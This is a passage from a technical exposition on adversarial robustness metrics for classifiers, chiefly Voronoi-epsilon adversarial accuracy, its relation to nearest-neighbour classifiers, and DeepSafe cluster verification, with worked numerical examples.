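| 2.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

$f_2$ and $f_3$ have the same SAA at every radius. A ball large enough to reach from a class A data point to the mistake below −4 also crosses the boundary at 0, so the data point fails with or without the mistake. At the two larger radii, $f_1$ has the highest SAA of the three. Its boundary is so far from class A that many class A data points still pass, while the well-placed boundary of $f_3$ is within reach of most data points on both sides.

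The genuine score reflects the mistake in $f_2$, but it has other faults. $f_1$ scores 0.75 at a radius of 0.001, where only one data point in two thousand is vulnerable, because the score is computed from four equally weighted end points and leaves out the rest of the data. The score can also rise with $\epsilon$, so a perfect score at one radius doesn't mean that the classifier is right at smaller ones. Kim and Malde therefore recommend comparing whole curves of the score against $\epsilon$.

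The permitted inputs also often form several separate pieces, which is a practical difficulty because an attack that changes the input in small steps can't easily move between them. An appendix to the 2020 version suggests allowing every distance up to $\epsilon$ instead of exactly $\epsilon$, and this variant became VAA.

### The ball and the cell

The Voronoi cell of a data point contains all inputs closer to it than to any other data point:

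$$\mathrm{Vor}(x) = \{x' : d(x,x') < d(z,x') \text{ for every other data point } z\}.$$

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2019), in *Adversarial Training with Voronoi Constraints*, had already used these cells in place of the epsilon-ball when training networks. Kim and colleagues combine the cell with the ball and use the combination for measurement:

$$R_{\text{Vor}}(\epsilon;x) = \mathrm{Vor}(x) \cap B(x,\epsilon).$$

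VAA is adversarial accuracy with this region. For $N$ data points,

$$a_{\text{Vor}}(\epsilon) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x \in X} \mathbb{1}\bigl[f(x') = c_x \text{ for every } x' \in R_{\text{Vor}}(\epsilon;x)\bigr],$$

where $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 if it is false. Kim and colleagues write the formula with a single worst input, which comes to the same thing under their condition on the loss. The condition matters a little more here than it does for SAA. The cell does not include its own edge, so a smooth loss could keep increasing towards the edge and never reach a maximum. A loss that depends only on the predicted class takes finitely many values when there are finitely many classes, so it always has one.

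The regions have to meet one requirement, which SAA violates at large radii:

$$x_i \ne x_j \;\Longrightarrow\; R(x_i) \cap R(x_j) = \emptyset.$$

No input can be closer to $x_i$ than to $x_j$ and also closer to $x_j$ than to $x_i$, so the cells don't overlap. Each data point lies only in its own region, so an attacker can never present one data point as a perturbed version of another. A classifier therefore no longer has to misclassify one of them to be robust at the other.

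Although each region is smaller than the ball, VAA covers the same inputs as SAA, except those with more than one nearest data point. Suppose $x'$ is in the ball around $x$ but outside the cell of $x$. Its nearest data point $w$ is at least as close as $x$, so $x'$ is also within $\epsilon$ of $w$. If $w$ is the only nearest data point, $x'$ belongs to the region of $w$. VAA therefore tests $x'$ against the label of $w$ only.

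In the earlier example, (1, 1) is in class A, (2, 1) is in class B, and $\epsilon = 1$. The vertical line $x = 1.5$ separates the two points' cells, so VAA tests the input (1.8, 1) only against the label B. A classifier that splits the plane at this line has a VAA of 1 on this pair, but an SAA of 0.

The definition implies that VAA is never below SAA, because its regions lie inside SAA's balls, and never above ordinary accuracy, because every region contains its data point. It also implies that VAA never rises as $\epsilon$ increases, unlike the genuine score.

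For a finite sample from the two intervals, such as −2, −1.5, −1, 1, 1.5 and 2, the VAA of $f_1$ is 5/6 at every positive radius. The VAA of $f_2$ is 1 up to $\epsilon = 2$ and 5/6 beyond it, and the VAA of $f_3$ is 1 at every radius. This ranking is sensible, but the size of the penalty depends on the sample. With a thousand evenly spaced data points in each interval, end points included, the mistakes of $f_1$ would still fall only in the cell of the data point 1, and its VAA would be 0.9995. This is because VAA counts the data points whose region contains an error, and a single cell can contain a large area of errors.

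### Three data points on a line

A smaller data set shows the difference from SAA. The points 0 and 1 belong to class A, the point 3 belongs to class B, and $\epsilon$ is 1.5. The cells meet halfway between neighbouring points, at 0.5 and 2.

| Data point | Class | Ball | Voronoi cell | Region for VAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | −1.5 to 1.5 | below 0.5 | −1.5 to 0.5 |
| 1 | A | −0.5 to 2.5 | 0.5 to 2 | 0.5 to 2 |
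| 3 | B | 1.5 to 4.5 | above 2 | 2 to 4.5 |

The regions exclude the cell edges, so neither 0.5 nor 2 belongs to any of them.

Suppose a classifier returns A below 1.2 and B from 1.2 upwards. The balls around 0 and 1 both contain 1.3, where it returns B, so both data points fail. The ball around 3 starts at 1.5 and lies entirely on the B side, so 3 passes and the SAA is 1/3. Under VAA, the input 1.3 counts only for its nearest data point, 1, which fails. The data points 0 and 3 pass, so the VAA is 2/3.

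With the boundary at 2 instead, the data point 0 passes under SAA because its ball ends at 1.5. The points 1 and 3 fail because the ball around 1 extends up to 2.5 and the ball around 3 extends down to 1.5, so both cross the boundary. The SAA is again 1/3. The VAA is 1 because every region it uses is on the correct side of the boundary.

Two more classifiers complete the comparison.

| Classifier | Accuracy | SAA | VAA |
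|---|---|---|---|
| boundary at 1.2 | 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| boundary at 2 | 1 | 1/3 | 1 |
| boundary at 2.6 | 1 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| A for every input | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

SAA is higher for a boundary at 2.6, which is 0.4 from the data point in class B, than for one at 2, which is 1 unit from both classes. A classifier that never returns B has the same high SAA as the one with the boundary at 2.6. This is the same effect as in Kim and Wang's unit square, where the boundary with the best SAA moved into the rarer class. Of all classifiers with a single boundary between 1 and 3, only the one with the boundary at 2 has a VAA of 1 at this radius.

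At $\epsilon = 1.5$, VAA is the same for a boundary at 1.2 as for one at 1.9, since the data point 1 fails in both cases. At smaller radii, VAA drops from 1 to 2/3 at $\epsilon = 0.2$ if the boundary is at 1.2, but stays at 1 until $\epsilon$ reaches 0.9 if the boundary is at 1.9. The ball therefore adds information about how far an error is from $x$. The cells alone would only show whether there is an error somewhere nearer to $x$ than to any other data point.

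The preference for a boundary at 2 comes entirely from the data and the metric. If the true class changes at 1.2, VAA gives a lower score to the classifier that is right everywhere. More data can also move the edge between the classes. Adding a class A point at 1.4 shifts the edge to 2.2. The classifier with its boundary at 2 still returns B at 2.1, which is now nearest to the new point, so its VAA falls from 1 to 3/4 even though it classifies the new point correctly.

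The score depends on the set $X$, so an evaluator has to specify whether $X$ is the training set, the test set or both together. Kim and colleagues use the training data and do not address generalisation to new data. The 2021 version writes the score as an average over $X$. The published version writes it as an expectation over the distribution $\mathcal{D}$, which a footnote defines as the average over the finite set.

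### Equality with SAA at small radii

VAA and SAA are equal when the radius is small enough. Let $d_{\min}$ be the smallest distance between any two data points. Kim and colleagues prove that

$$a_{\text{Vor}}(\epsilon) = a_{\text{std}}(\epsilon) \quad \text{whenever } \epsilon < \tfrac{1}{2} d_{\min},$$

where $a_{\text{std}}$ is SAA. Take any $x'$ in the ball around $x$, and let $z$ be any other data point. The triangle inequality gives $d(x,z) \le d(x,x') + d(x',z)$, and therefore

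$$d(x',z) \;\ge\; d(x,z) - d(x,x') \;\ge\; d_{\min} - \epsilon \;>\; 2\epsilon - \epsilon \;=\; \epsilon \;\ge\; d(x,x').$$

So $x'$ is closer to $x$ than to $z$. Since $z$ was arbitrary, $x'$ is in the cell of $x$, and the whole ball lies inside the cell. The two adversary regions are then identical for every data point, so the two scores are equal. The proof uses only the symmetry of $d$ and the triangle inequality, so it holds for any metric.

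The inequality has to be strict. For the pair (1, 1) and (2, 1) at a radius of exactly 0.5, the shared midpoint limits SAA to one half. VAA excludes the midpoint because it is on the edge of both cells, so VAA can still reach 1.

The minimum runs over all pairs of data points, including pairs with the same label, so it is not enough for the classes to be far apart. In the three-point data set, the classes are 2 apart and the two points in class A are 1 apart. Suppose $\epsilon = 0.9$, which is less than half the distance between the classes, and the classifier with its boundary at 2 also wrongly returns B between 0.75 and 0.85. This interval is in the balls around both 0 and 1, so the SAA is 1/3. But every input in it is nearer to 1 than to 0, so the mistake counts only against the data point 1 in the VAA, which is 2/3.

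In this case, SAA and VAA differ only in how many data points a mistake counts against. As long as the radius is less than half the distance between the classes, they require the same label at every tested input. A classifier with a perfect score on one then has a perfect score on the other, apart from inputs that tie. Conflicts over the label begin only when balls from different classes meet. Kim and colleagues could have removed the conflict with accuracy by requiring disjoint regions only for data points with different labels. Their stricter requirement also ensures that each input is tested once.

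### Letting the radius grow

VAA does not conflict with accuracy at any radius, and Kim and colleagues use this freedom to define global Voronoi-epsilon robustness:

$$a_{\text{global}} = \lim_{\epsilon \to \infty} a_{\text{Vor}}(\epsilon).$$

The limit always exists. VAA never rises with $\epsilon$, and with $N$ data points it can only take the values $0, 1/N, 2/N, \dots, 1$, so it eventually stays constant. In the limit, the ball no longer restricts which points are tested, and a data point passes only if $f$ returns its label throughout its Voronoi cell. A classifier that returns the label of the nearest data point therefore has a global robustness of 1.

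The cells cover every input except those with no unique nearest data point, which Kim and colleagues call the Voronoi boundary. With Euclidean distance, the boundary consists of flat pieces with no volume, such as the vertical line between the two points in the plane. Under some other metrics, it can fill whole areas.

The global score is strict at the outer data points, whose cells extend to infinity if the input space does. In the three-point example, $f$ has to return B at 3.5 and also at a million. $f_2$ fails because it makes a mistake more than two units from any data point. Image inputs are bounded because every colour value is between 0 and 1. No two colour images of 32 by 32 pixels are more than $\sqrt{3072} \approx 55$ apart in Euclidean distance, so VAA reaches its limit at that radius or earlier. Most inputs at such distances are not pictures of anything. It is doubtful that a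 classifier should label them like their nearest training image, so a low global score is hard to interpret without the curve at smaller radii.

### Finding the region from a few neighbours

A Voronoi cell has one constraint for each of the other data points. With the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, this makes 49,999 constraints per image. Most of them have no effect when the radius is moderate, and the 2021 version by Kim and colleagues shows which ones an evaluator can leave out. (The published version omits this part.)

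Each constraint defines a half-space, the set of inputs closer to $x$ than to one particular data point $z$:

$$HS(x,z) = \{x' : d(x,x') < d(z,x')\}.$$

The cell is the intersection of all of these. If $z$ is more than $2\epsilon$ away from $x$, the proof from the small-radius case shows that the whole ball is already inside $HS(x,z)$, so this constraint removes nothing. Let $z_1, z_2, \dots$ be the other data points in order of distance from $x$. If

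$$\epsilon < \tfrac{1}{2} d(x, z_{m+1}),$$

then the $m$ nearest neighbours give the exact region:

$$R_{\text{Vor}}(\epsilon;x) = B(x,\epsilon) \cap HS(x,z_1) \cap \dots \cap HS(x,z_m).$$

When $m = 0$, this is the ball. The equality with SAA is the special case in which no data point is required to have any neighbours.

For larger radii, using only $m$ neighbours gives bounds on VAA. Keeping the full ball but applying only the $m$ half-spaces may leave out some constraints. The attacker may then search a region larger than the true one, so the score is a lower bound. Shrinking the ball's radius to $\tfrac{1}{2}d(x,z_{m+1}) - \tau$, for some small $\tau > 0$, ensures that the missing constraints have no effect. This region lies inside the true one, so the score is an upper bound.

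In the three-point data set with $\epsilon = 1.5$ and $m = 1$, the nearest neighbour of the data point 1 is 0, and the next is 3, at a distance of 2. The exact region is 0.5 to 2. The larger region, computed without the point 3, extends to 2.5, while the smaller one stops just short of 2. With the classifier boundary at 1.2, the data point 1 fails in both regions and the other two points pass, so both bounds are 2/3 and the second neighbour isn't needed. With the boundary at 2, the data point 1 fails in the larger region but passes in the smaller one, so the bounds are 2/3 and 1, and the second neighbour is needed to establish that the true value is 1.

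These bounds hold for the exact worst case, but in practice an evaluator only has attacks, which can miss errors. The upper bound remains valid, because missing errors in the smaller region only raises the score. The lower bound can fail, because an attack on the larger region may miss an error that lies in the true region, and the measured score can then exceed VAA. To guarantee a lower bound, the evaluator would have to prove that $f$ makes no error in the larger region, for example with a certification method.

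### Attacking inside a cell

With Euclidean distance, the half-spaces have flat edges. Squaring both sides of $\|x' - x\| < \|x' - z\|$ and cancelling $\|x'\|^2$ leaves a linear condition on $x'$:

$$(z - x)\cdot x' < \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(\|z\|^2 - \|x\|^2\bigr).$$

A cell is therefore convex, meaning it contains the straight line between any two of its inputs. The ball is also convex, so their intersection is convex and forms a single connected piece, unlike the region in the genuine score.

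This makes it possible to adapt the standard projected gradient attack, which repeatedly moves the input a small step in the direction that increases the loss. If a step leaves the permitted region, the attack replaces the new input with a nearby permitted one, usually by projection. Projecting an input onto a set means replacing it with the closest input in that set. For VAA, Kim and Malde's 2020 version projects first onto the ball and then onto the cell.

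One might worry that the projection onto the cell pushes the input out of the ball again. It cannot, because the cell is convex and contains $x$. Let $u$ be an input in the ball and $p$ its projection onto the cell. For a convex set, the direction from $p$ to $u$ makes an angle of at least 90 degrees with the direction from $p$ to any point of the set, including $x$. In symbols, $(u-p)\cdot(x-p) \le 0$, and hence

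$$\|u-x\|^2 = \|u-p\|^2 + \|p-x\|^2 - 2(u-p)\cdot(x-p) \;\ge\; \|p-x\|^2.$$

The projection is never farther from $x$ than $u$ was. As $u$ was within $\epsilon$ of $x$, so is $p$.

In the earlier example, the data point (1, 1) has the neighbour (2, 1) and $\epsilon = 1$. If a gradient step leads to (2.2, 1.9), which is 1.5 away from (1, 1), projecting onto the ball gives (1.8, 1.6), at a distance of exactly 1. This input is on the wrong side of the cell's edge at 1.5, so projecting onto the cell moves it to (1.5, 1.6), about 0.78 from the data point. The closest permitted input to (2.2, 1.9) is actually about (1.5, 1.87), but the attack only needs to stay inside the region.

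The reverse order also works with Euclidean distance. Projecting onto the ball moves an input in the cell straight towards $x$, and the input stays in the cell because the cell is convex and contains $x$.

The edge does not belong to the cell, so the attack has to stop slightly before it, for instance at 1.499 instead of 1.5. When several neighbours restrict the region, projecting onto one half-space can push the input out of another. Projecting onto the cell then means solving a small optimisation problem to find the closest input that satisfies all the linear conditions at once. For images, colour values must also stay between 0 and 1. This condition is convex too and holds at $x$, so it can be added to the same problem.

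*Adversarial Examples for k-Nearest Neighbor Classifiers Based on Higher-Order Voronoi Diagrams* (Sitawarin, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, 2020) searches Voronoi cells for the smallest perturbation that changes the answer of a k-nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels an input by a vote among its $k$ closest data points. Each cell contains the inputs that share the same $k$ closest data points. The classifier's answer is therefore constant within a cell, and the geometry of the cells determines how robust the classifier is. VAA instead uses Voronoi cells to determine the required label, and it can test any kind of classifier.

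Kim and colleagues prove properties of VAA and illustrate it in the plane, but they report no measurements on trained networks. *On the Significance of Distance in Machine Learning* (Kim, 2023), a doctoral thesis that includes the paper, presents VAA as a way to extend the study of robustness from local to global. The thesis also found that distances between inputs in a network's internal representation resembled the original distances more closely after robust training than after ordinary training. This fits the idea that robust networks learn something about nearest neighbours, but it does not measure their VAA.

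Since then, no one seems to have published a VAA figure for any trained network. The computation needed to find neighbours is unlikely to be the reason. Comparing all pairs of CIFAR-10 training images takes about four trillion multiplications, which a current graphics card can do in under a minute. The attack differs from the usual one only in the extra projection.

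## Whether the nearest-neighbour classifier is itself a reference model

The 1-NN classifier gives every input the label of its nearest data point, so it gives the label VAA requires at every point VAA tests. Kim and colleagues prove that essentially no other classifier does this at every radius. Their definition may therefore have a simple reference model, the 1-NN classifier, rather than none.

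### The only classifier with a perfect score

Let $f_{\text{NN}}$ be the 1-NN classifier built from the data set $X$ and the metric $d$. Theorem 1 of Kim and colleagues makes two claims:

- $f_{\text{NN}}$ has a global robustness of 1.
- Any classifier with a global robustness of 1 agrees with $f_{\text{NN}}$ at every input that lies in a Voronoi cell.

The first claim holds because any $x'$ in $R_{\text{Vor}}(\epsilon;x)$ lies in the cell of $x$, so its only nearest data point is $x$ and $f_{\text{NN}}(x') = c_x$. This is true for every data point at every radius, so VAA is always 1 and its limit is also 1.

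For the converse, suppose that $f$ has a global robustness of 1. VAA never rises with the radius and never exceeds 1, so it can only have a limit of 1 if it equals 1 at every radius. Since it is an average of $N$ zeros and ones, every data point must pass at every radius. Now take any input $x'$ in a cell, say the cell of $x$, and choose the radius $\epsilon^* = d(x,x')$. Then $x'$ is in the ball as well as the cell, so it belongs to $R_{\text{Vor}}(\epsilon^*;x)$. Because $x$ passes at this radius,

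$$f(x') = c_x = f_{\text{NN}}(x').$$

Kim and Malde (2020), in *Proper Measure for Adversarial Robustness*, had already proved a similar theorem for genuine adversarial accuracy.

The theorem assumes that every data point has exactly one label. If the same image occurs twice with different labels, no point is strictly closer to one copy than to the other, so both copies' cells are empty. Real data sets contain a few such duplicates, which an evaluator would have to remove first. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, found one in SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers.

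The theorem also does not determine how a classifier with a perfect score labels inputs on the cell edges. In the three-point data set, with 0 and 1 in class A and 3 in class B, the input 0.5 is equally far from 0 and 1. Both are in class A, so 1-NN returns A, but VAA does not test this input, so a classifier with a perfect score may return B there. This hardly matters with Euclidean distance, but under $l_\infty$ ties can fill whole areas, and two classifiers with perfect scores can disagree throughout them.

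### Agreement near the data

Since $f_{\text{NN}}(x') = c_x$ everywhere in the region of $x$, we can write VAA without mentioning the labels:

$$a_{\text{Vor}}(\epsilon) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x \in X} \mathbb{1}\bigl[f(x') = f_{\text{NN}}(x') \text{ for every } x' \in R_{\text{Vor}}(\epsilon;x)\bigr].$$

Kim and colleagues conclude that VAA measures agreement with 1-NN. SAA equals VAA when the radius is below half the smallest distance between data points, so they conclude that SAA also measures this agreement at those radii. They think many methods for training robust networks have unintentionally trained them to imitate 1-NN near the data.

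This is correct, but it is hardly specific to 1-NN. At such radii, every classifier with a perfect SAA, including 1-NN, is constant in each ball and right at its centre, so SAA measures agreement with any of them equally well. Yang and colleagues construct another such classifier for the case where the full classes, and not just the sampled data, are at least $2r$ apart. It assigns an input to the class with the nearest possible member, whether or not that member was sampled. It has a perfect SAA at any radius below $r$, but they point out that it differs from 1-NN built from any finite sample. A high SAA at a small radius is therefore no evidence that a network resembles 1-NN farther from the data.

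### 1-NN as the base classifier

Maximising VAA does not by itself make 1-NN a reference model, because SAA has an optimal classifier too. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification*, approximate this classifier by removing as few training points as possible until no two points with different labels are within $2\epsilon$ of each other. For the three-point data set at $\epsilon = 1.5$, this removes the only class B point. 1-NN on the remaining points always returns A, and its SAA of 2/3 is the highest any classifier can reach. It would be odd to call this classifier the reference model of SAA, since SAA takes its labels from the original data points and not from the classifier's output. VAA, however, requires the output of 1-NN at each input it tests, so the objection that 1-NN is a reference model is more serious for VAA.

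One can make it precise by using 1-NN as the base classifier $g$ in the definition of Suggala and colleagues, which only allows perturbations that leave the output of $g$ unchanged. At a data point, $g(x) = c_x$. The condition $g(x') = g(x)$ then means that the nearest data point to $x'$ has the label $c_x$, whether or not it is $x$ itself. Apart from cell edges, the adversary region becomes

$$R_{\text{same}}(\epsilon;x) = B(x,\epsilon) \cap \bigcup_{z \in X,\; c_z = c_x} \mathrm{Vor}(z).$$

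This is the part of the ball inside the same-class region, the union of the cells of all data points that share the label of $x$. The cell of $x$ is one of them, so

$$R_{\text{Vor}}(\epsilon;x) \subseteq R_{\text{same}}(\epsilon;x) \subseteq B(x,\epsilon).$$

Let the same-class score $a_{\text{same}}$ be the share of data points for which $f$ returns $c_x$ throughout $R_{\text{same}}$. If $f$ is right on all the data, this is one minus the adversarial risk. Otherwise one also has to subtract the ordinary risk. A larger region can only make it harder to pass, and therefore

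$$a_{\text{std}}(\epsilon) \le a_{\text{same}}(\epsilon) \le a_{\text{Vor}}(\epsilon).$$

For the three-point data set at $\epsilon = 1.5$, the scores are as follows.

| Classifier | SAA | Same-class score | VAA |
|---|---|---|---|
| boundary at 1.2 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| boundary at 2 | 1/3 | 1 | 1 |
| boundary at 2.6 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

With the boundary at 1.2, an attacker can move the data point 0 to 1.3. The nearest data point is then 1, which is also in class A, so 1-NN still returns A while the classifier returns B. The data point 0 therefore fails under the same-class score but passes under VAA, which counts the error at 1.3 only against the data point 1.

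Apart from ties, the same-class score and VAA test the same inputs, those within $\epsilon$ of some data point, and both require the classifier to agree with 1-NN on each of them, so a classifier with a perfect score on one has a perfect score on the other. The scores differ only in how many data points an error counts against. VAA is therefore equivalent to a score with 1-NN as its reference model and its own way of counting errors, so the objection is right.

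Under the exact-in-the-ball definition of Gourdeau and colleagues, with 1-NN as the true class, a data point fails if $f$ disagrees with 1-NN anywhere in its ball, including on the other side of the class boundary. The classifier with its boundary at 1.2 then scores 0, because even the data point at 3 is within 1.5 of an error, at 1.6.

### How far an attacker may go within a class

If the correct label is still A at 1.3, an attacker who starts from the data point 0 has no reason to stop at 0.5, where that point's cell ends. The same-class score is a more natural estimate of how many data points an attacker could exploit than VAA, which can be too high.

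Khoury and Hadfield-Menell made a similar choice when they trained networks inside Voronoi cells. Their formal objective uses the full cell, but their experiments use only constraints from other classes, because they saw no benefit in restricting the attacker within a class. For each training point, they take the ten nearest points from each of the other classes, which gives 90 constraints when there are ten classes.

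With all the constraints from other classes, the region would contain every input closer to $x$ than to any data point with a different label. *Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness* (Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri, 2021) defines its robustness regions this way, except that it measures distances to every input where the other class is at least as probable, not just to sampled data. The data-based version contains the cell of $x$ because it has fewer constraints, and it lies inside the same-class region because the nearest data point to any input in it must share the label of $x$. For the data point 0 at $\epsilon = 1.8$, the cell ends at 0.5, this region at 1.5, and the same-class region at the edge of the ball, 1.8.

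This intermediate region may be the most practical of the three. With Euclidean distance it is convex, like the cell, and suits the projected gradient attack. The same-class region, by contrast, can consist of many separate pieces if the cells of the class are scattered among those of other classes. However, the intermediate region lacks VAA's property that each error counts against only one data point.

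### What a fixed reference settles

Kim and colleagues argue that having to approximate the Bayes classifier makes the meaning of robustness depend on the approximation chosen, whereas VAA needs only $X$ and $d$. They say VAA therefore needs no reference model. Elsewhere they make the narrower and more accurate claim that it avoids an external classifier.

Avoiding an external classifier is still useful. 1-NN requires no training, so there is no architecture, random initialization or stopping time to choose. Two evaluators who use the same data and metric get the same reference, and they can compute its label for any input, which they can't do with human judges.

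These advantages depend on the metric being simple. Let $h$ be any classifier that gets every data point right, and define

$$d_h(x,y) = d(x,y) + M \cdot \mathbb{1}[h(x) \ne h(y)],$$

where $M$ is larger than the greatest distance between any two inputs. This is a valid metric. The triangle inequality holds because, if $h$ gives $x$ and $z$ different classes, it must also give $y$ a different class from at least one of them. Under $d_h$, every data point in the class $h(x')$ is closer to $x'$ than any data point in another class. As long as the data contain every class, 1-NN under $d_h$ is therefore identical to $h$. For colour images of 32 by 32 pixels with Euclidean distance, $M = 56$ is large enough.

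Someone could thus present any reference model, including a trained network, as "data and a metric". Nobody would choose $d_h$ by accident, but a learned metric can bring a trained model into the definition less obviously. The reply that nothing is trained holds for a metric such as the Euclidean distance, fixed before the evaluation.

Even then, the reference can be wrong. Suggala and colleagues find that accuracy and robustness conflict again when the base classifier is not a Bayes classifier. This conflict does not arise on $X$ itself. Every data point has a single label, so if we treat $X$ as the entire distribution, any classifier that labels every point correctly, including 1-NN, is a Bayes classifier. The lack of conflict between accuracy and VAA is therefore closely related to their Theorem 1, with the data set in place of the true distribution.

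1-NN is often not a Bayes classifier on new data. Wang and colleagues give its error rate with unlimited data as $2R^*(1-R^*)$, where $R^*$ is the error rate of the Bayes classifier. If a random 10% of labels are wrong and the true classes are otherwise clear, the Bayes classifier disagrees with 10% of new labels and 1-NN with 18%, because either the new label or the neighbour's label may be wrong. A classifier that does not reproduce the wrong labels in $X$ fails at those data points and has a VAA of at most about 0.9. To score 1, a classifier would have to repeat each wrong label throughout that data point's cell.

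Wang and colleagues also prove that where both classes have a positive probability, the robustness of 1-NN falls to zero as the data set grows. Data points with different labels become arbitrarily close together, so a tiny perturbation can change the prediction. The VAA of 1-NN is still 1, because the cells shrink too. A classifier can therefore have a perfect global score even when almost any perturbation changes its predictions.

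A vote among more neighbours can fix this. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri use an ideal reference that gives each input the Bayes label of the nearest input that can occur in the data. In one of their examples, the inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the probability of class 1 at $x$ is $x$ itself, so the ideal reference changes class once, at 0.5. They prove that a $k$-nearest-neighbour classifier does not converge to it, in their sense of matching its robustness, if $k$ grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of data points, which includes $k = 1$. Convergence is possible if $k$ grows faster, but then an evaluator has to choose $k$, and the resulting reference may disagree with the labels of some data points.

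### The same error in a larger data set

VAA depends on the data points as well as on the classifier and its reference. Suppose we add a class A point at 0.5 to the three-point data set. 1-NN still changes class at 2, and a classifier with its boundary at 1.2 still makes the same error between 1.2 and 2. At $\epsilon = 1.5$, the error counts only against the point at 1 under VAA, so three of the four points pass and the score rises from 2/3 to 3/4. Under the same-class score, an attacker can reach the error from 0, 0.5 and 1, so only the point at 3 passes and the score falls from 1/3 to 1/4.

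More points between 0 and 1 make the difference larger.

| Class A points | Class B points | Same-class score | VAA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 only | 3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 0 and 1 | 3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 0, 0.5 and 1 | 3 | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| 99 evenly spaced from 0 to 1 | 3 | 1/100 | 99/100 |

The classifier and 1-NN are the same in every row. Eppstein (2021), in *Finding Relevant Points for Nearest-Neighbor Classification*, calls a training point relevant if removing it would change the 1-NN classifier, and proves that removing all the other points together leaves the classifier unchanged. Here only points 1 and 3 are relevant. The other class A points have no effect on the reference, but each counts as much towards the scores as a relevant point.

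The 99% and the 1% both accurately describe the classifier with 99 class A points. Nearly all of its cells are free of errors, and an attacker can reach an error from nearly all of the data points. Neither percentage measures how large the error is, and neither can be compared with a figure from another data set.

Computing the scores from the relevant points alone would only partly solve the problem, because it would also change which inputs are within $\epsilon$ of the data. With only 1 and 3 left, the input −1 would no longer be tested at $\epsilon = 1.5$. Eppstein also suggests, as a rough guide, that $n$ points in $m$ dimensions might have on the order of $n^{(m-1)/m}$ relevant ones. This is about $\sqrt{n}$ in the plane, where most points would be redundant, but close to $n$ in 3,072 dimensions, where few could be removed.

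### Training data, test data or both

Kim and colleagues state that Theorem 1 holds only when the 1-NN classifier and the cells are built from exactly the same data, whether that is the training data or the test data. Suppose the three-point data set is the training set and the test set has class A points at 0.2 and 1.8 and a class B point at 3.2. The edge between the classes is at 2 for the training set, 2.5 for the test set and 2.4 for the two sets together. The table gives the VAA of the three 1-NN classifiers at $\epsilon = 1.5$.

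| Classifier | Cells from training data | Cells from test data | Cells from both |
|---|---|---|---|
| boundary at 2 (1-NN on training data) | 1 | 2/3 | 5/6 |
| boundary at 2.5 (1-NN on test data) | 2/3 | 1 | 5/6 |
| boundary at 2.4 (1-NN on both) | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1 |

All three classifiers classify all six points correctly. Their scores differ only because the boundary between the classes is in a slightly different place for each data set.

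If the cells come from the training data, a classifier can get a perfect score by storing the training set, so the score doesn't measure performance on new inputs. Cells from the test data avoid this, but a perfect score then requires a boundary that depends on the test labels, which the classifier should not have seen. A score below 1 is then partly due to sampling, as with the boundary at 2 in the example.

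Using both the training and test sets gives the reference more labels, but CIFAR-10 has five training images for every test image, so training images would dominate an average over both sets. One could build the cells from both sets and average only over the test points. VAA would then leave out errors in the cells of training points, even if an attacker could reach those errors from a test image with the same label.

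The same-class score handles this combination better because the points that define the reference can differ from the points where attacks start. An evaluator could build 1-NN from both sets and start attacks only from the test images. Apart from ties, additional training images would then change a test image's adversary region only where they change the output of 1-NN. Because the reference includes the test images, it gives each of them its own label. A reference built from the training set alone would misclassify some test images, and the definition would treat those mistakes as correct answers.

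## Other scores based on labelled neighbours

Like VAA, three other methods evaluate a network using the labels of nearby data. DeepSafe groups data points into clusters and uses the label of each cluster. Deep k-nearest neighbours uses the labels of the training points whose representations inside the network are most similar to the input's. Cell-based reliability assessment uses labels assigned to the cells of a grid.

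### DeepSafe: one label per cluster

In *DeepSafe*, Gopinath, Katz and colleagues (2017) first divide the labelled data into clusters with k-means. This algorithm assigns each data point to the closest of $k$ centres, moves each centre to the mean of its points, and repeats until the assignment stops changing. The first run uses one cluster per class. They then run k-means again inside any cluster that contains several labels, until every cluster has a single label $l$.

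Each cluster then defines a candidate region containing every input within a distance $r$ of the cluster's centre $m$. Gopinath and colleagues set $r$ to the average distance of the cluster's points from $m$ rather than the largest, which would extend the region into sparse areas where the true class is less certain. They assume that every input in the region belongs to class $l$. This assumption is more plausible when the points are close together, so they check the densest clusters first.

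The check uses Reluplex, a verifier, which can prove statements about all the inputs in a region. For each other label $l'$, it searches for an input $x'$ with

$$\|x' - m\|_1 \le r \quad\text{and}\quad s(x', l') \ge s(x', l),$$

where $s$ is the network's score for a label. If the verifier proves that no such input exists for any $l'$, the region is safe. A region can also be safe against some labels only, which may be enough in practice. A self-driving car might tolerate mistaking a green light for yellow, but not a red light for green.

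The first test used a network from ACAS Xu, a system that tells unmanned aircraft which way to turn to avoid a collision. It has five inputs, such as the distance to the other aircraft, and five possible answers. About 2.7 million labelled inputs produced 7,100 clusters with more than one point. Gopinath and colleagues ran the verifier on the 40 densest, for up to 12 hours each.

| Outcome | Clusters |
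|---|---|
| Safe against every other label | 18 |
| Safe against some labels, no answer in time for the rest | 9 |
| No answer in time for any label | 3 |
| Counterexample found | 6 |

The reported outcomes cover only 36 of the 40 clusters. The network's developers wanted counterexamples to have the same heading and speeds as nearby inputs that the network gets right. Four of the six clusters still had counterexamples under this restriction. The developers confirmed that these were errors but thought them unimportant.

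Gopinath and colleagues built the ACAS Xu clusters with Euclidean distance, but Reluplex cannot handle that distance, so they checked an $l_1$ ball of the same radius. The "safe" verdicts therefore apply only to the $l_1$ ball, which lies inside the Euclidean one and, in five dimensions, has about 5% of its volume.

On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, no region was safe. The 60,000 training images formed 4,524 clusters with several images and 3,029 with a single image. In eight of the ten densest clusters, the verifier found a counterexample for every wrong label. In the other two, it found counterexamples for all but one wrong label.

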